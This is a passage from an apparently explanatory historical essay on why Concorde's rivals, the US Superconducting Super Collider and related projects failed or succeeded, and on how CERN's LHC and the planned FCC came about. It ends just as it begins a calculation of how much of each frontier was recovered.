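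Most of Concorde's customers had gone before the oil crisis began in October 1973. Of the 16 airlines that held options when the aircraft first flew, 12 had given them up by the end of June 1973. Historians often blame the rise in oil prices, and Mc Loughlin (2025), in *Return of the Mach*, writes that the crisis "put paid to Concorde". Pan Am did expect fuel to become more expensive, so the fear of higher prices played some part in its decision. The actual increase mattered mainly because it stopped airlines from coming back, as they could have done if British Airways and Air France had shown that the aircraft made money. A full Concorde flew about 16 passenger-miles on a gallon of fuel and a full 747 about 46, so every rise in the price added nearly three times as much to Concorde's fuel cost per passenger-mile.

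The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in 1973 and ruled out supersonic journeys such as New York to Los Angeles. The Concordes that the American airline Braniff operated between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980 had to stay below the speed of sound. The FAA had announced in April 1970 that it intended to impose the ban, while the United States was still developing its own SST, so the cancellation did not cause the ban. Boeing and its airline customers might have fought to weaken it, though, if Boeing had had an SST to sell.

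The cancellation may have made more difference in New York. The federal government approved trial flights to Washington and New York in February 1976, but the Port Authority, which runs Kennedy Airport, barred Concorde because of its noise. The court fight lasted until October 1977, when the Supreme Court declined to keep the ban in place, and regular flights began the following month. An American SST would have needed the same runways, so American manufacturers and airlines would have had their own reasons to oppose the Port Authority. McLean counts these disputes over landing rights among the causes of Concorde's poor results. They kept Concorde off its best route for nearly two years, but they cannot explain the lost orders, because nearly all the airlines had dropped out before the dispute began.

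### Successors that nobody built

Concorde's makers designed an improved version with more fuel, a modified wing and quieter engines that did not need afterburners. It would have flown further and opened more routes, but they never built it. The lack of orders for the existing model is enough to explain why, though the loss of the American rival may also have had some influence, since Britain had wanted a larger Concorde chiefly to compete with Boeing. British and French companies later worked on a new Mach 2 airliner, which stalled in the early 2000s, and Tupolev never built its proposed Tu-244.

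The Nixon administration told NASA in early 1972 to have the technology for a better SST ready within three to four years. Nixon requested $46 million for the programme in the 1974 budget, but opponents in Congress saw this as an attempt to restart the SST and cut the request to $10.1 million. NASA's most promising idea was an engine that could change how air flowed through it, making it quieter at take-off and more efficient at different speeds. By the early 1980s, supporters of the research believed that fares on a new SST might nearly match ordinary tourist fares, but the funding ended before anyone could build one to test this.

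NASA and Boeing tried again in the 1990s with the High Speed Civil Transport, a design for about 300 passengers at Mach 2.4. For this project, a converted Tu-144 made 27 research flights near Moscow between 1996 and 1999. *A Qualitative Piloted Evaluation of the Tupolev Tu-144 Supersonic Transport* describes three flights in which two American research pilots tested how it handled. Boeing eventually abandoned the project because it could not get costs low enough to offer fares that passengers would pay. American Heritage quotes a spokesman as saying, "You and I couldn't afford to fly in the darn things." This is some of the best evidence that the original American target was a poor one, because Boeing failed despite nearly three decades of better technology and substantial government support.

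The latest attempt is also American. In January 2025 the XB-1, a small test aircraft built by the private company Boom Supersonic, broke the sound barrier over the Mojave Desert. Boom plans an airliner, Overture, that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. AOPA reported in November 2025 that commercial flights were expected to start in 2029. United, American and Japan Airlines have placed advance orders, but the history of Concorde's options is a good reason not to count these as sales. Mc Loughlin thinks Overture's chances depend on whether companies will still pay high fares for their staff to meet in person.

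The rules on noise may also change. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with noise standards. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin nose and a shape that keeps its shock waves from merging, which should reduce the sonic boom to a quieter thump. If this works and regulators accept it, a future airliner could fly the inland routes that Concorde never had. As of December 2026, no airline operates a supersonic aircraft, and Overture would be slower than Concorde even if Boom delivered it on time.

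## Why did the United States cancel the Superconducting Super Collider?

When Congress cancelled the Super Collider in October 1993, its closest foreign rival, CERN's Large Hadron Collider, was still a plan that European governments had not approved. Concorde, by contrast, was already past the planning stage in 1971.

The American project began in 1983. Physicists at CERN had just discovered the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, while Isabelle, the American machine meant to find them, was still unfinished. A panel advising the Department of Energy recommended starting at once on a much more powerful proton collider, of 20 to 40 TeV. According to Riordan, the panel also considered a cheaper option, in which the United States would finish Isabelle while Fermilab, the national accelerator laboratory near Chicago, designed a collider of 4 to 5 TeV for about $600 million.

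About 250 scientists and engineers worked on the design, according to an official chronology that RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)* reproduces. They published it in 1986 with a collision energy of 40 TeV, more than 20 times that of Fermilab's Tevatron, then the most powerful collider in the world. Around 10,000 superconducting magnets, which carry current without resistance, would line the 87-kilometre ring.

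President Reagan approved the project in January 1987 and encouraged the physicists to "throw deep", according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). The government received 43 site proposals and in November 1988 chose Ellis County, Texas, south of Dallas. Many physicists had wanted to build at Fermilab in Illinois, which already had accelerators and experienced staff. Riordan estimates starting from scratch in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost, but he doubts the government could have given Illinois such a valuable project without a competition.

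Construction began in 1991. In August 1992 engineers successfully tested a string of full-size magnets, six weeks ahead of schedule. By autumn 1993 the builders had sunk 17 shafts and bored 77,065 feet (about 23.5 kilometres) of tunnel, just over a quarter of the main ring. The whole project was about one-fifth complete and had cost roughly $2 billion, including $400 million from Texas.

### The price and the completion date

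The two figures given for the original cost, $4.4 billion and $5.3 billion, are the same estimate. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that the lower figure is in 1988 prices and the higher one allows for inflation during construction.

In January 1991 the Department of Energy raised the cost estimate to $8.25 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Cost of Super Collider Climbs* attributes most of the increase to design changes that scientists had requested. Because of simulations of protons circling the ring ten million times, the designers had decided to widen the opening in the main magnets from 4 to 5 centimetres and double the energy at which protons entered the ring. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, proposed saving hundreds of millions of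 dollars by reducing the collision energy to 35 TeV, but nearly all his colleagues disagreed.

In 1993, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that the collider would cost more than $11 billion. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Rezendes (1993) told a House subcommittee that the Department of Energy had left out $1.2 billion, much of it for the detectors that would record the collisions, and that a new delay would add at least $1.6 billion.

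The delay came from President Clinton's own budget. In a letter to the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee on 16 June 1993, Clinton asked for $640 million for the coming year and defended a "stretched-out" schedule as a way to control costs. Five months earlier, the outgoing energy secretary had said that keeping the project within three months of its schedule would take $1.2 billion that year. Clinton was therefore asking Congress to save the collider under a plan that would delay it and raise its cost.

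The expected completion date moved back by more than six years between 1987 and 1993:

| Date of estimate | Expected cost | Expected completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 | Rezendes |
| 1989 | about $6 billion | 1998 | Mervis, in *SSC Faces Uphill Battle for Funds* |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | end of September 1999 | Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request* |
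| June 1993 | more than $11 billion | end of 2002 | Rezendes |

The date slipped to 1998 after Congress refused to pay for any construction in 1988. The 1999 date depended on annual funding that Congress then failed to provide in full, so the end of 2002 is the better date for measuring how much time was lost to the cancellation. Even that date was optimistic, because the department had told its planners to assume that Congress would supply whatever money they needed after 1998. Rezendes warned that if funding stayed at the level Clinton proposed for 1995 to 1997, the collider might never be finished.

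### The votes

In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction, and in 1991 it voted 251 to 165 against cancelling the project. In the summer of 1992 it voted to end the collider, but the Senate saved it.

The House voted against the collider again on 24 June 1993, by 280 to 141 according to Voteview. (The American Institute of Physics's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) has 280 to 150.) House Speaker Thomas Foley then kept the collider's opponents off the House-Senate committee negotiating a single bill, and the committee restored all $640 million.

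On 19 October, the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with an instruction to terminate the project, according to Voteview and AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993), published the next day. The American Physical Society's later history, *October 1993*, gives the vote as 283 to 143. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, had told members that a small group of negotiators was sabotaging the House's decision. Resentment of the negotiators may have hardened some opponents, but it probably changed few votes, because the result was almost identical to June's.

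Two days later the negotiators agreed to spend the $640 million on closing down the project. The Senate accepted this 89 to 11, and Clinton signed the bill at the end of the month, calling the termination "a serious loss" for particle physics, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

### Competing explanations

The collider's critics constantly cited its cost. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written a week after the October vote, quotes a senior energy official who said in 1989 that the department would build the machine for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1993 Congress was looking for spending to cut, and a new member said that voting against the collider would show voters that the House was serious about waste. Of the 113 first-term members who voted, 81 opposed it. Their votes widened the margin but did not decide the outcome, since the other members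 opposed the collider 201 to 111.

Cost alone cannot explain the outcome, because the space station had many of the same problems and survived. The House kept the station alive by a single vote in June 1993, the same week it voted against the collider. The station supported more jobs than the collider and spread them over more of the country. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory complained that his project was big enough to be an obvious target but did not employ enough people to protect it. The two projects competed for money and attention, but there is little sign that Congress killed one to pay for the other. The collider lost both of its 1993 votes by 139, so contracts in a few more districts would not have saved it.

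There is detailed evidence that the project was mismanaged. Its contract required Universities Research Association, the group of universities that ran it, to set up a system for tracking cost and progress. The association gave this low priority and produced its first monthly report in December 1992, nearly four years after winning the contract. Energy officials' analysis for GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found the work on tunnels and buildings 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule. The Department of Energy still told Congress that the project had kept to its 1991 cost and schedule. John Dingell, who chaired a House hearing in June 1993, ranked it among the worst cases of contract mismanagement his committee had seen.

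The project suffered partly from a clash between its physicists and the engineers it had recruited from the defence industry. Riordan thinks a new project manager had brought costs under better control by 1993, but too late to repair the collider's reputation. A panel of physicists reviewing the project in 1994 found no technical obstacle that would have stopped it, although four-fifths of the work, including mass production of the magnets, remained to be done.

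Foreign governments were supposed to contribute $1.7 billion, but only about $15 million had arrived by December 1992, and the Department of Energy expected no more than $400 million by 1999. The expected shortfall of $1.3 billion was only about an eighth of the final cost estimate, but it gave opponents a simple argument that other countries did not want the machine enough to pay for it. The government had made fundraising harder from the start. The day after Reagan's approval was announced, his energy secretary called the collider "an American project" while saying he wanted other countries to share as much of the cost as possible. Those countries would be paying for a machine whose design and location the Americans had already decided.

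Japan was the main hope for foreign money. Its officials expected President George H. W. Bush to ask for money in person when he visited Tokyo in early 1992, but he fell ill during the trip and the talks produced nothing. The Japanese also doubted that Congress would keep funding the project. Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, and George Brown, the chairman of the House science committee, later described a downward spiral in which the lack of foreign money weakened support in Congress, which in turn put off foreign governments.

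The end of the Cold War probably weakened support for the collider, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The Reagan administration had promoted it as a way to restore American leadership, and national prestige counted for less once the Soviet Union was gone. In May 1993 GAO reported that the collider would bring no direct national security benefits, according to AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993). The House turned against the project between 1991 and 1992, around the time of the Soviet collapse. But this was also a time of recession, and the estimated cost had recently jumped by more than half. AIP's list of reasons for the termination, drawn up within days, does not mention the Cold War.

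Riordan argues that the collider was too large and expensive for any country to lead alone, and borrows Panofsky's description of it as "a bridge too far". The wish to leap ahead of Europe pushed the design to 40 TeV, because a 20 TeV machine would have been too close to what CERN could eventually build. A project that big needed a new site, a new laboratory and engineers from outside physics, which raised the cost and weakened the physicists' control. Riordan believes that a smaller collider at Fermilab would have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson years before CERN did.

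White House memos that became public in 2014 finally convinced Riordan. In early 1993 O'Leary had circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly that the request might suggest the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter.

The memos show that the collider ranked low among the president's priorities. The federal government could have afforded $11 billion over a decade if it had made the machine a priority. But Webre had calculated in 1988 that even the original version would take up 13% of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences for five years. That was a large share for a field with about 2,200 active researchers, and scientists in other fields objected. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids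 and liquids, said that the results of particle physics were almost completely irrelevant to real life and to the rest of science. Riordan's thesis is most convincing as a claim about political support. The physicists had chosen a project that needed more support than they could raise at home, and they had designed it in a way that discouraged help from abroad.

### "Just join the LHC"

Congress knew about the European alternative from the beginning. In 1987 CERN's director-general, Herwig Schopper, told a congressional committee that Europe would never fund a machine as large as the Super Collider. He proposed a smaller collider in a tunnel that CERN was already building and invited the United States to join, according to The Scientist's *Europe Balks at Support for Collider*.

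Webre presented joining CERN as a formal option for Congress. It would cost American taxpayers $600 million to $1 billion, compared with $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion for the Super Collider. Because the particles inside a proton share its energy, each machine could explore phenomena at only a fraction of its total collision energy, up to 3 or 4 TeV for the American machine and 1 or 1.5 TeV for the European one. Physicists expected the most interesting discoveries, including the Higgs boson, at up to about 1 TeV, so the cheaper machine might well be enough.

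CERN's collider was also the riskier design. It needed stronger magnets than anyone had yet made, and collisions might occur faster than existing detectors could record them. With only one such collider in the world, a breakdown would stop all research at those energies. Webre also pointed out that the European governments might refuse to pay for it, which would leave Congress facing the same decision again. In 1993 those governments still had not committed to funding it.

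Opponents of the Super Collider asked why American physicists did not "just join the LHC project" and save taxpayers billions of dollars. Riordan believes fear of this question helped keep the design at 40 TeV in 1990, when Panofsky wanted to reduce it. If so, the European plan hurt the American project both by discouraging a smaller design that would have cost less and by giving Congress a cheaper alternative.

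In the 1971 SST debate, supporters of the American project argued that foreigners would build the aircraft anyway. In 1993, opponents of the collider pointed to a foreign machine, while the Department of Energy insisted that no other collider, existing or planned, could explore the same physics. The department was right about energy. It is unclear how many votes the European option changed, and AIP does not list it among the causes of the cancellation. It probably made the cancellation easier to defend, but members who wanted to cut spending already had a reason to vote for it.

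### What happened afterwards

The laboratory had more than 2,000 employees, including over 250 foreign scientists and engineers from 38 countries. Full-time staff received up to 90 days of termination pay. A 1994 survey by the journal *Science* found that about half of the project's scientists had left physics, some for jobs in finance. Many employees also lost money on their homes because so many had to sell at once.

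Workers filled in the shafts, and rainwater collected in the tunnel. A businessman bought the site in 2006 to turn it into a data centre but died soon afterwards. A chemical company took over the buildings in 2012.

Cancelling the collider did not bring the rest of physics the extra money that some of the project's critics had hoped for. Within particle physics, the purchasing power of the Department of Energy's operating and equipment budgets was about 20% lower in 1995 than in 1990, according to AIP's *Funding Scenarios* (1994). Much of that period came before the cancellation, so the cancellation cannot account for the whole fall. Reagan's officials had promised to pay for the collider with new money, but it had competed with existing laboratories for funds.

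Physics Today reported in July 1994 that politicians and scientists abroad had become openly wary of joining American projects. American particle physicists had less choice about working with Europe. At a House hearing in January 1994, most witnesses favoured helping CERN build the LHC or its detectors. AIP's *Vision for the Future of High-Energy Physics* (1994) records that a government advisory panel agreed that spring and recommended that the United States join the LHC, which American politicians had once hoped to surpass.

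## How did CERN's Large Hadron Collider take over?

CERN had been working seriously on the LHC for ten years when Congress voted to cancel the Super Collider in October 1993, although a common account says CERN started the LHC because of the cancellation. The idea dated from about 1976, and the launch of the American project prompted serious work on it in 1983. The cancellation removed the main argument against paying for the European machine.

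### A tunnel for two machines

In the late 1970s CERN was planning the Large Electron-Positron collider, or LEP, which would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. John Adams, then one of CERN's two directors-general, did not like electron machines. Around 1976 he wrote in a notebook that if CERN built LEP, the tunnel should be big enough to hold a proton machine later. By 1977, according to CERN (1997), it was clear that digging the tunnel made more economic sense if a successor could reuse it.

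Riordan's interview *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (2010) gives an insider's account of what followed. Llewellyn Smith, a British theorist who became CERN's director-general in January 1994, had argued in the late 1970s for the full 27-kilometre ring. Others, including the Italian physicist Carlo Rubbia, wanted a much smaller one, just large enough to study the Z boson. The smaller tunnel would have curved too tightly for protons at anything near the LHC's energy.

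CERN began serious work on the proton machine only in the summer of 1983, when the American advisory panel proposed its collider of 20 to 40 TeV. CERN set up a working group within months and held a workshop in Lausanne in March 1984. Riordan writes that the Europeans then thought they could reach 18 TeV in the LEP tunnel. The American proposal for a competing collider had therefore helped start the LHC, much as Concorde had prompted Kennedy's SST.

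CERN could not yet promise to build a second large machine. Its member governments had only just agreed to pay for LEP, and Britain had opened an inquiry into leaving the laboratory. (When the question reached a cabinet committee, several ministers called CERN a waste of money, but Margaret Thatcher overruled them.) Herwig Schopper, then director-general, felt unable to ask for another machine of unknown cost, and without a commitment to build it he could not offer the Americans a share.

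The Americans were not looking for partners. In 1984, Llewellyn Smith asked Panofsky why the United States did not open its collider to other countries. Panofsky replied that partners might triple the money, but friction between governments would reduce the gain to a doubling, which the United States could manage alone. Japanese physicists, who had hoped that all the main countries would plan a machine together, were furious.

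Rubbia became director-general in 1989 and kept the LHC project going while the Super Collider went ahead. He argued that the LHC's higher luminosity would make up for its lower energy, and in 1990 he said that it could be running by 1997, alongside LEP. Llewellyn Smith considered that date nonsense. Few Europeans signed up to work on the American machine, however, and he suspects that Rubbia's forceful personality was one reason.

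In December 1991 the CERN Council, where member governments make the laboratory's main decisions, agreed unanimously that the LHC was the right next machine. It asked for a complete proposal by December 1993. The Council could not have been reacting to the Super Collider's cancellation, because the House of Representatives had voted in 1991 to keep the project. CERN delivered the proposal on time, two months after Congress cancelled the Super Collider.

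### Would Europe have built it anyway?

The 1991 resolution committed no money. Before the Super Collider ran into financial trouble in 1990, Llewellyn Smith did not believe that CERN could build the LHC alongside it. In March 1992, while deciding whether to stand for director-general, he still expected the Council to reject the LHC if the Super Collider looked secure. On a drive back from a workshop in Evian, Schopper persuaded him that the American machine would probably fail because its costs were rising too fast, Japan had not joined, and Congress could not decide whether the project was national or international. Three months later, the House voted for the first time to end the project.

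The Super Collider was then scheduled to be finished in 1999, with almost three times the LHC's energy, so European governments would have had an obvious reason to refuse to fund the LHC. Paying for a smaller machine that might open later would have looked like duplication, and Llewellyn Smith expected to find it very difficult to defend.

Llewellyn Smith's account is one man's memory, recorded just over 16 years after the cancellation, and he says Rubbia had convinced most people at CERN that the LHC might go ahead regardless. But Llewellyn Smith wrote the 1993 plan and had to persuade the governments to back it, so few people were in a better position to judge. Saying that the LHC depended on a rival's failure also does not flatter CERN. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* likewise credits the end of the Super Collider with unblocking the situation.

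The LHC therefore looks a lot like the imaginary 20-metre telescope whose builders would have given up if the 30-metre one had gone ahead. CERN had the idea, the tunnel and the design before the Super Collider was cancelled, but without the cancellation it probably would not have had the money. Europe's particle physicists would then probably have had to find a different project, and Llewellyn Smith did not know what.

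### Approval in two stages

Even with no competitor, the LHC was hard to sell. Rubbia had told the Council that it would cost about 1.9 billion Swiss francs. In May 1993 Giorgio Brianti, who was leading the design, estimated 2.8 billion for the machine and its experimental areas. Rubbia thought the governments would never accept this and left his successor to present it. Lyn Evans, whom Llewellyn Smith had chosen to lead construction, cut a couple of hundred million francs from the machine's cost, partly by using ordinary magnets instead of superconducting ones in the lines that carry protons into the ring. The managers also looked for ways to count inflation that would make the new figure seem closer to the old one. That December, CERN (1993) proposed a machine that would cost 2.23 billion francs and start in 2002.

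CERN's Council had hoped to decide on the LHC by mid-1994, but that June Germany and the United Kingdom withheld their approval. A British minister explained in Hansard's *HL Deb 18 July 1994 vol 557 cc9-10* (1994) that the two countries first wanted to settle whether CERN's host states, France and Switzerland, would pay extra. Both hosts offered voluntary contributions, and the Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December 1994.

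The member states insisted on building the LHC within a constant budget, which meant building it slowly. CERN (1994) announced a plan for a first stage of 10 TeV in 2004 and a second of 14 TeV by 2008. Europhysics News (1995) called the first stage a "missing magnet" phase, because each section of the ring would hold two bending magnets instead of three. This would reduce the energy by roughly a third. If countries outside CERN offered enough money by 1997, the Council would consider building the full machine in a single stage.

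The offers came in a year early:

| Contributor | Contribution to the LHC |
|---|---|
| United States | $531 million, for the accelerator and two detectors |
| Japan | 8.85 billion yen |
| Russia | 67 million Swiss francs for the accelerator and the same again for detectors |
| Canada | 30 million Canadian dollars, in equipment and services |
| India | $12.5 million, for the accelerator |

On 20 December 1996, when the American agreement had been drafted but not yet signed, the CERN Council decided to build the LHC in a single stage and have it ready in 2005 (CERN, 1996).

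### What the cancellation changed

Soon after the vote in Congress, The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that American physicists saw the LHC as the most likely place to continue their work. By late 1997 more than 550 scientists from nearly 60 American universities and six national laboratories were helping to design and build its detectors. CERN expected about a quarter of all American experimental particle physicists to do research there.

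Agreeing on the money took longer. In 1994 a panel chaired by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell suggested that the United States contribute about $400 million. Llewellyn Smith asked for $1 billion, which American officials told him was outrageous. He pointed out that they had asked Japan for $2 billion towards the Super Collider on behalf of about 100 Japanese physicists, whereas more than 500 Americans had signed up for the LHC.

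Congress nearly blocked even the smaller contribution. In March 1997 Joe Barton, a Texas Republican whose district had housed the Super Collider, came out strongly against it. He and many of his colleagues still resented what they saw as Europe's failure to support the American machine, according to *Revised LHC deal quiets congress*. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, led the effort to change the draft agreement, and negotiators revised it to guarantee American scientists a role in the research.

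The two sides signed the agreement on 8 December 1997. It was the first time the United States had contributed significantly to building an accelerator abroad. Of the $531 million, $200 million was for the accelerator and $331 million for the detectors, all in components and materials rather than cash. American companies would receive $90 million of the accelerator money in orders.

At the exchange rate Riordan uses for 1996, the US contribution to the accelerator came to a little under a tenth of the machine's estimated cost. The LHC did not depend on it, since CERN's Council had approved the two-stage version in 1994 without any firm American commitment. Foreign money brought the planned date for full energy forward from 2008 to 2005. The United States was the largest contributor outside CERN's membership, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying for the LHC while it was struggling to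 pay for the Super Collider.

The Americans also made the project more expensive. Llewellyn Smith says CERN underestimated the cost of the underground experimental halls partly because it made its first detailed estimate before the Americans joined, when it expected simpler detectors. Some of the American contribution therefore paid for better experiments than the Europeans had planned, rather than relieving European budgets.

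The Super Collider's cancellation helped the LHC far more than it hurt it. Losing a competitor may have slowed the project, but that explains at most a small part of its late start. Rubbia had promised a 1997 start when the Super Collider was due in 1999. After the cancellation, no other laboratory could reach these energies first, and the LHC's planned start moved from 2002 to 2005 and later to 2007. Continued competition might have made the member states less willing to freeze their contributions, but by Llewellyn Smith's account they would more probably have refused to pay at all. The later delays came mainly from shortages of money and trouble with the magnets. CERN also still had a rival in the search for the Higgs boson, Fermilab's Tevatron, which kept looking until 2011.

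### Why CERN could finish

CERN already had a costly tunnel, which housed the LEP collider from 1989 to 2000, and machines from earlier experiments that could give the LHC's protons their initial acceleration. The tunnel was too cramped for two complete rings of magnets, so the designers ran both beams through the same magnets in separate pipes, which made the magnets about 25% cheaper than those for two separate rings. The main technical risk was whether the magnets would be strong enough. In April 1994, eight months before the CERN Council's vote on the LHC, the first full prototype exceeded the design field on its first attempt.

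Llewellyn Smith thinks the lack of a team hurt the Super Collider more than the lack of buildings. People who have never worked together need months to find out which of their colleagues are any good. CERN's accelerator builders had just finished LEP, and Evans led the LHC from design to completion. Llewellyn Smith dealt with governments and left the machine to Evans. He recalls that his only design decision was to paint the magnets Oxford blue.

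CERN's governing Council also works very differently from a congressional committee. Each member state sends two delegates, typically a scientist and a politician or official, and pays a share of the budget based on its national income. The Council usually decides on major projects by consensus. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb argue in *Tunnel Visions* that this insulated the laboratory from politics in any one country. No parliament could summon Evans to explain an overrun under oath, as Congress could summon the Super Collider's director, and the LHC did not face an annual vote on whether to continue. An unhappy government could complain in the Council or leave CERN with at least a year's notice.

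CERN still had to get a budget approved every year, and its members could be difficult. Under a rule adopted with the LHC in 1994, the budget needed the support of a majority of countries that together paid at least 70% of it. Germany paid 22.5%, so it could block a budget with one other large contributor. Llewellyn Smith says the Council's founding delegates had defended CERN to their governments, but since the late 1960s delegates had increasingly tried to control CERN on their governments' behalf.

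In August 1996, before the LHC had its final approval, Germany announced that it needed to cut its contribution to CERN, Physics Today (1997) reported. The other members refused to make an exception for one country, so they cut every member's payments below the levels planned two years earlier, by 7.5% in 1997 and by 9.3% from 2001.

The Council protected the LHC's funding and made the rest of the laboratory absorb the loss. CERN closed several long-running experiments, which Llewellyn Smith called "the price we must pay for the LHC", and its staff took a 2.5% cut in take-home pay in exchange for extra holiday. The Council also let CERN spread its payments until 2008, three years after the machine was supposed to be ready. Clinton proposed that Congress stretch out the Super Collider's funding too, but each year of delay gave the project's opponents another chance to cancel it.

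The LHC also had large overruns. In 2001 CERN found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than planned, and moved its completion from 2005 to 2007. The Council ordered an outside review under the French physicist Robert Aymar, whom it later made director-general. CERN also borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. Riordan gives the 1996 cost as 2.8 billion francs, and by 2009 it had grown by over half, to more than 4.3 billion. Including staff and equipment from partner countries, the total approached $10 billion.

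The Super Collider had the larger overrun, its estimated cost having roughly doubled before Congress stopped it, and the LHC's extra cost was spread over some 20 countries. *How much is too much?*, a study of collider costs as a share of national income, attributes the LHC's success to this cost sharing. These differences make it hard to tell how much credit the Council deserves. A consensus of governments might not have saved an $11 billion machine either, but the LHC was cheaper partly because its designers knew they needed the Council's approval.

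A tunnel and an experienced laboratory were not enough by themselves. The Soviet Union had both at Protvino, south of Moscow, where it began building a proton accelerator called UNK in 1983. UNK was meant to produce 3 TeV beams in a 21-kilometre ring, and eventually collisions at 6 TeV. Workers completed the ring tunnel in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, but Russia could not afford the magnets to fill it and abandoned the machine later in the decade. There is no sign that the American cancellation contributed to this. Half-built projects tend to carry on, but UNK, which was further along than the LHC in 1993, failed when the one state paying for it ran out of money. Russia contributed to the LHC instead.

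### From first beam to the Higgs boson

Protons first circled the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test. The liquid helium that cooled the magnets burst out and damaged dozens of them. Repairs took more than a year, and the LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009, at only 0.9 TeV.

CERN's engineers worried that other connections might fail at high currents, so they decided to run the machine at half its design energy. It reached 7 TeV in March 2010, as *Experimental verification of the standard model of particle physics* recounts, and 8 TeV two years later. This was enough to find the Higgs boson, which CERN announced in July 2012. The engineers then spent two years strengthening the connections. The LHC reached 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, but it had never run at its design energy of 14 TeV when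 it shut down for its upgrade in mid-2026.

CERN needed some luck to find the Higgs with the LHC at half power. When the Americans chose a collision energy of 40 TeV for the Super Collider, theorists could not say how heavy the particle would be. The designers wanted to be sure of an answer even if the relevant collisions between the protons' constituents needed as much as 2 TeV. The Higgs turned out to have a mass equivalent to 0.125 TeV. Riordan and his co-authors describe the LHC as somewhat fortuitously the right size for its main goal. If the Higgs had been much heavier, Europe's inability to match the Super Collider's energy would have mattered much more.

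### The next collider

CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new tunnel under France and Switzerland. The tunnel would be about 91 kilometres long, slightly longer than the Super Collider's ring would have been. The CERN Council made the FCC its preferred next flagship on 22 May 2026 and aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to CERN (2026). The LHC should keep running until 2041.

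The first version of the FCC would collide electrons and positrons at 240 GeV (0.24 TeV), according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), so it would not break the LHC's energy record. Electrons, unlike protons, are not made of smaller particles, so all of their energy is available in a collision, and 240 GeV is enough to produce a Higgs boson together with a Z boson. The collisions are also much cleaner, which would let physicists measure the Higgs far more precisely than the LHC can. The ring has to be so long because electrons lose energy quickly on tight bends.

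A proton collider could later reuse the tunnel, as the LHC reused LEP's. With magnets as strong as the LHC's, a ring of that length would reach about 47 TeV, which is above the Super Collider's target, and CERN hopes to use stronger ones. But the proton collider would not start until around the 2070s, and nobody has approved even the first collider planned for the tunnel.

The main obstacle is money. WinFuture (2026), in *Nachfolger des LHC*, put the cost at about €16 billion in October and expected difficult negotiations. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, described the science as settled but the funding as unresolved. CERN also has to deal with the people who would live above the tunnel. France held a public debate on the project from 2 June to 1 October 2026, which Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin (2026), in *Projet FCC du CERN*, describe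 from the participating physicists' point of view. More than 2,400 people attended the debate's meetings, according to Terra (2026), in *Haute-Savoie*, and the commission that ran the debate was due to give its assessment on 3 December. CERN has to respond to that assessment.

Until recently, CERN also had a competitor in China, which had designed a very similar machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), with a proton collider to follow in the same tunnel. The CEPC was much cheaper than the FCC and could have opened years earlier. In December 2025, news reports said China had shelved it after the government left it out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, called this an opportunity for Europe.

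The decision left CERN in a similar position to October 1993, with a rival gone and foreign physicists looking for somewhere to work. Wang Yifang, who leads the Chinese project, said his team would apply again in 2030 unless CERN had approved the FCC by then, in which case they would drop their own machine and ask to join. This time CERN has no empty tunnel waiting, and it needs several times as much money. If the CERN Council rejects the FCC in 2028, China may revive its collider, or nobody may build one. Since both designs start with electrons, the LHC will probably hold the record for collision energy for decades either way.

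## How much of each frontier was recovered, and how late?

Neither Concorde nor the LHC reached the design target of its American rival. Concorde's shortfall is in Mach numbers and the LHC's is in TeV, so comparing them requires a common scale. One option is to divide the advance that the follower made by the advance that the cancelled project was meant to make:

share recovered = ln(follower's level ÷ previous record) ÷ ln(design target ÷ previous record)

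Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes equal ratios count equally, so going from 1 to 10 TeV counts the same as going from 10 to 100 TeV. A share of 0 means the follower only matched the old record, and a share of 1 means it reached the target. The shares below are calculated from the speeds and energies already given. They are not official assessments, and the measure is not a standard one.

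Ratios are best justified in particle physics. King argues in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* that the ratios between particle masses probably matter more than the differences, because the known particles are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale. An extra 10 TeV would greatly improve a 2 TeV collider but add little to a 100 TeV one. This reasoning doesn't apply to aircraft speeds, so ratios between them need a second check.

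### The collider

The record that the Super Collider was meant to beat belonged to Fermilab's Tevatron. Its first collisions, in October 1985, reached 1.6 TeV, three times the previous record, which CERN had held, according to Symmetry's *First Tevatron collision* (2010). Fermilab's *Tevatron Milestones* dates the first collisions at 1.8 TeV to 30 November 1986. With a target of 40 TeV and an LHC that reached 13.6, the calculation is:

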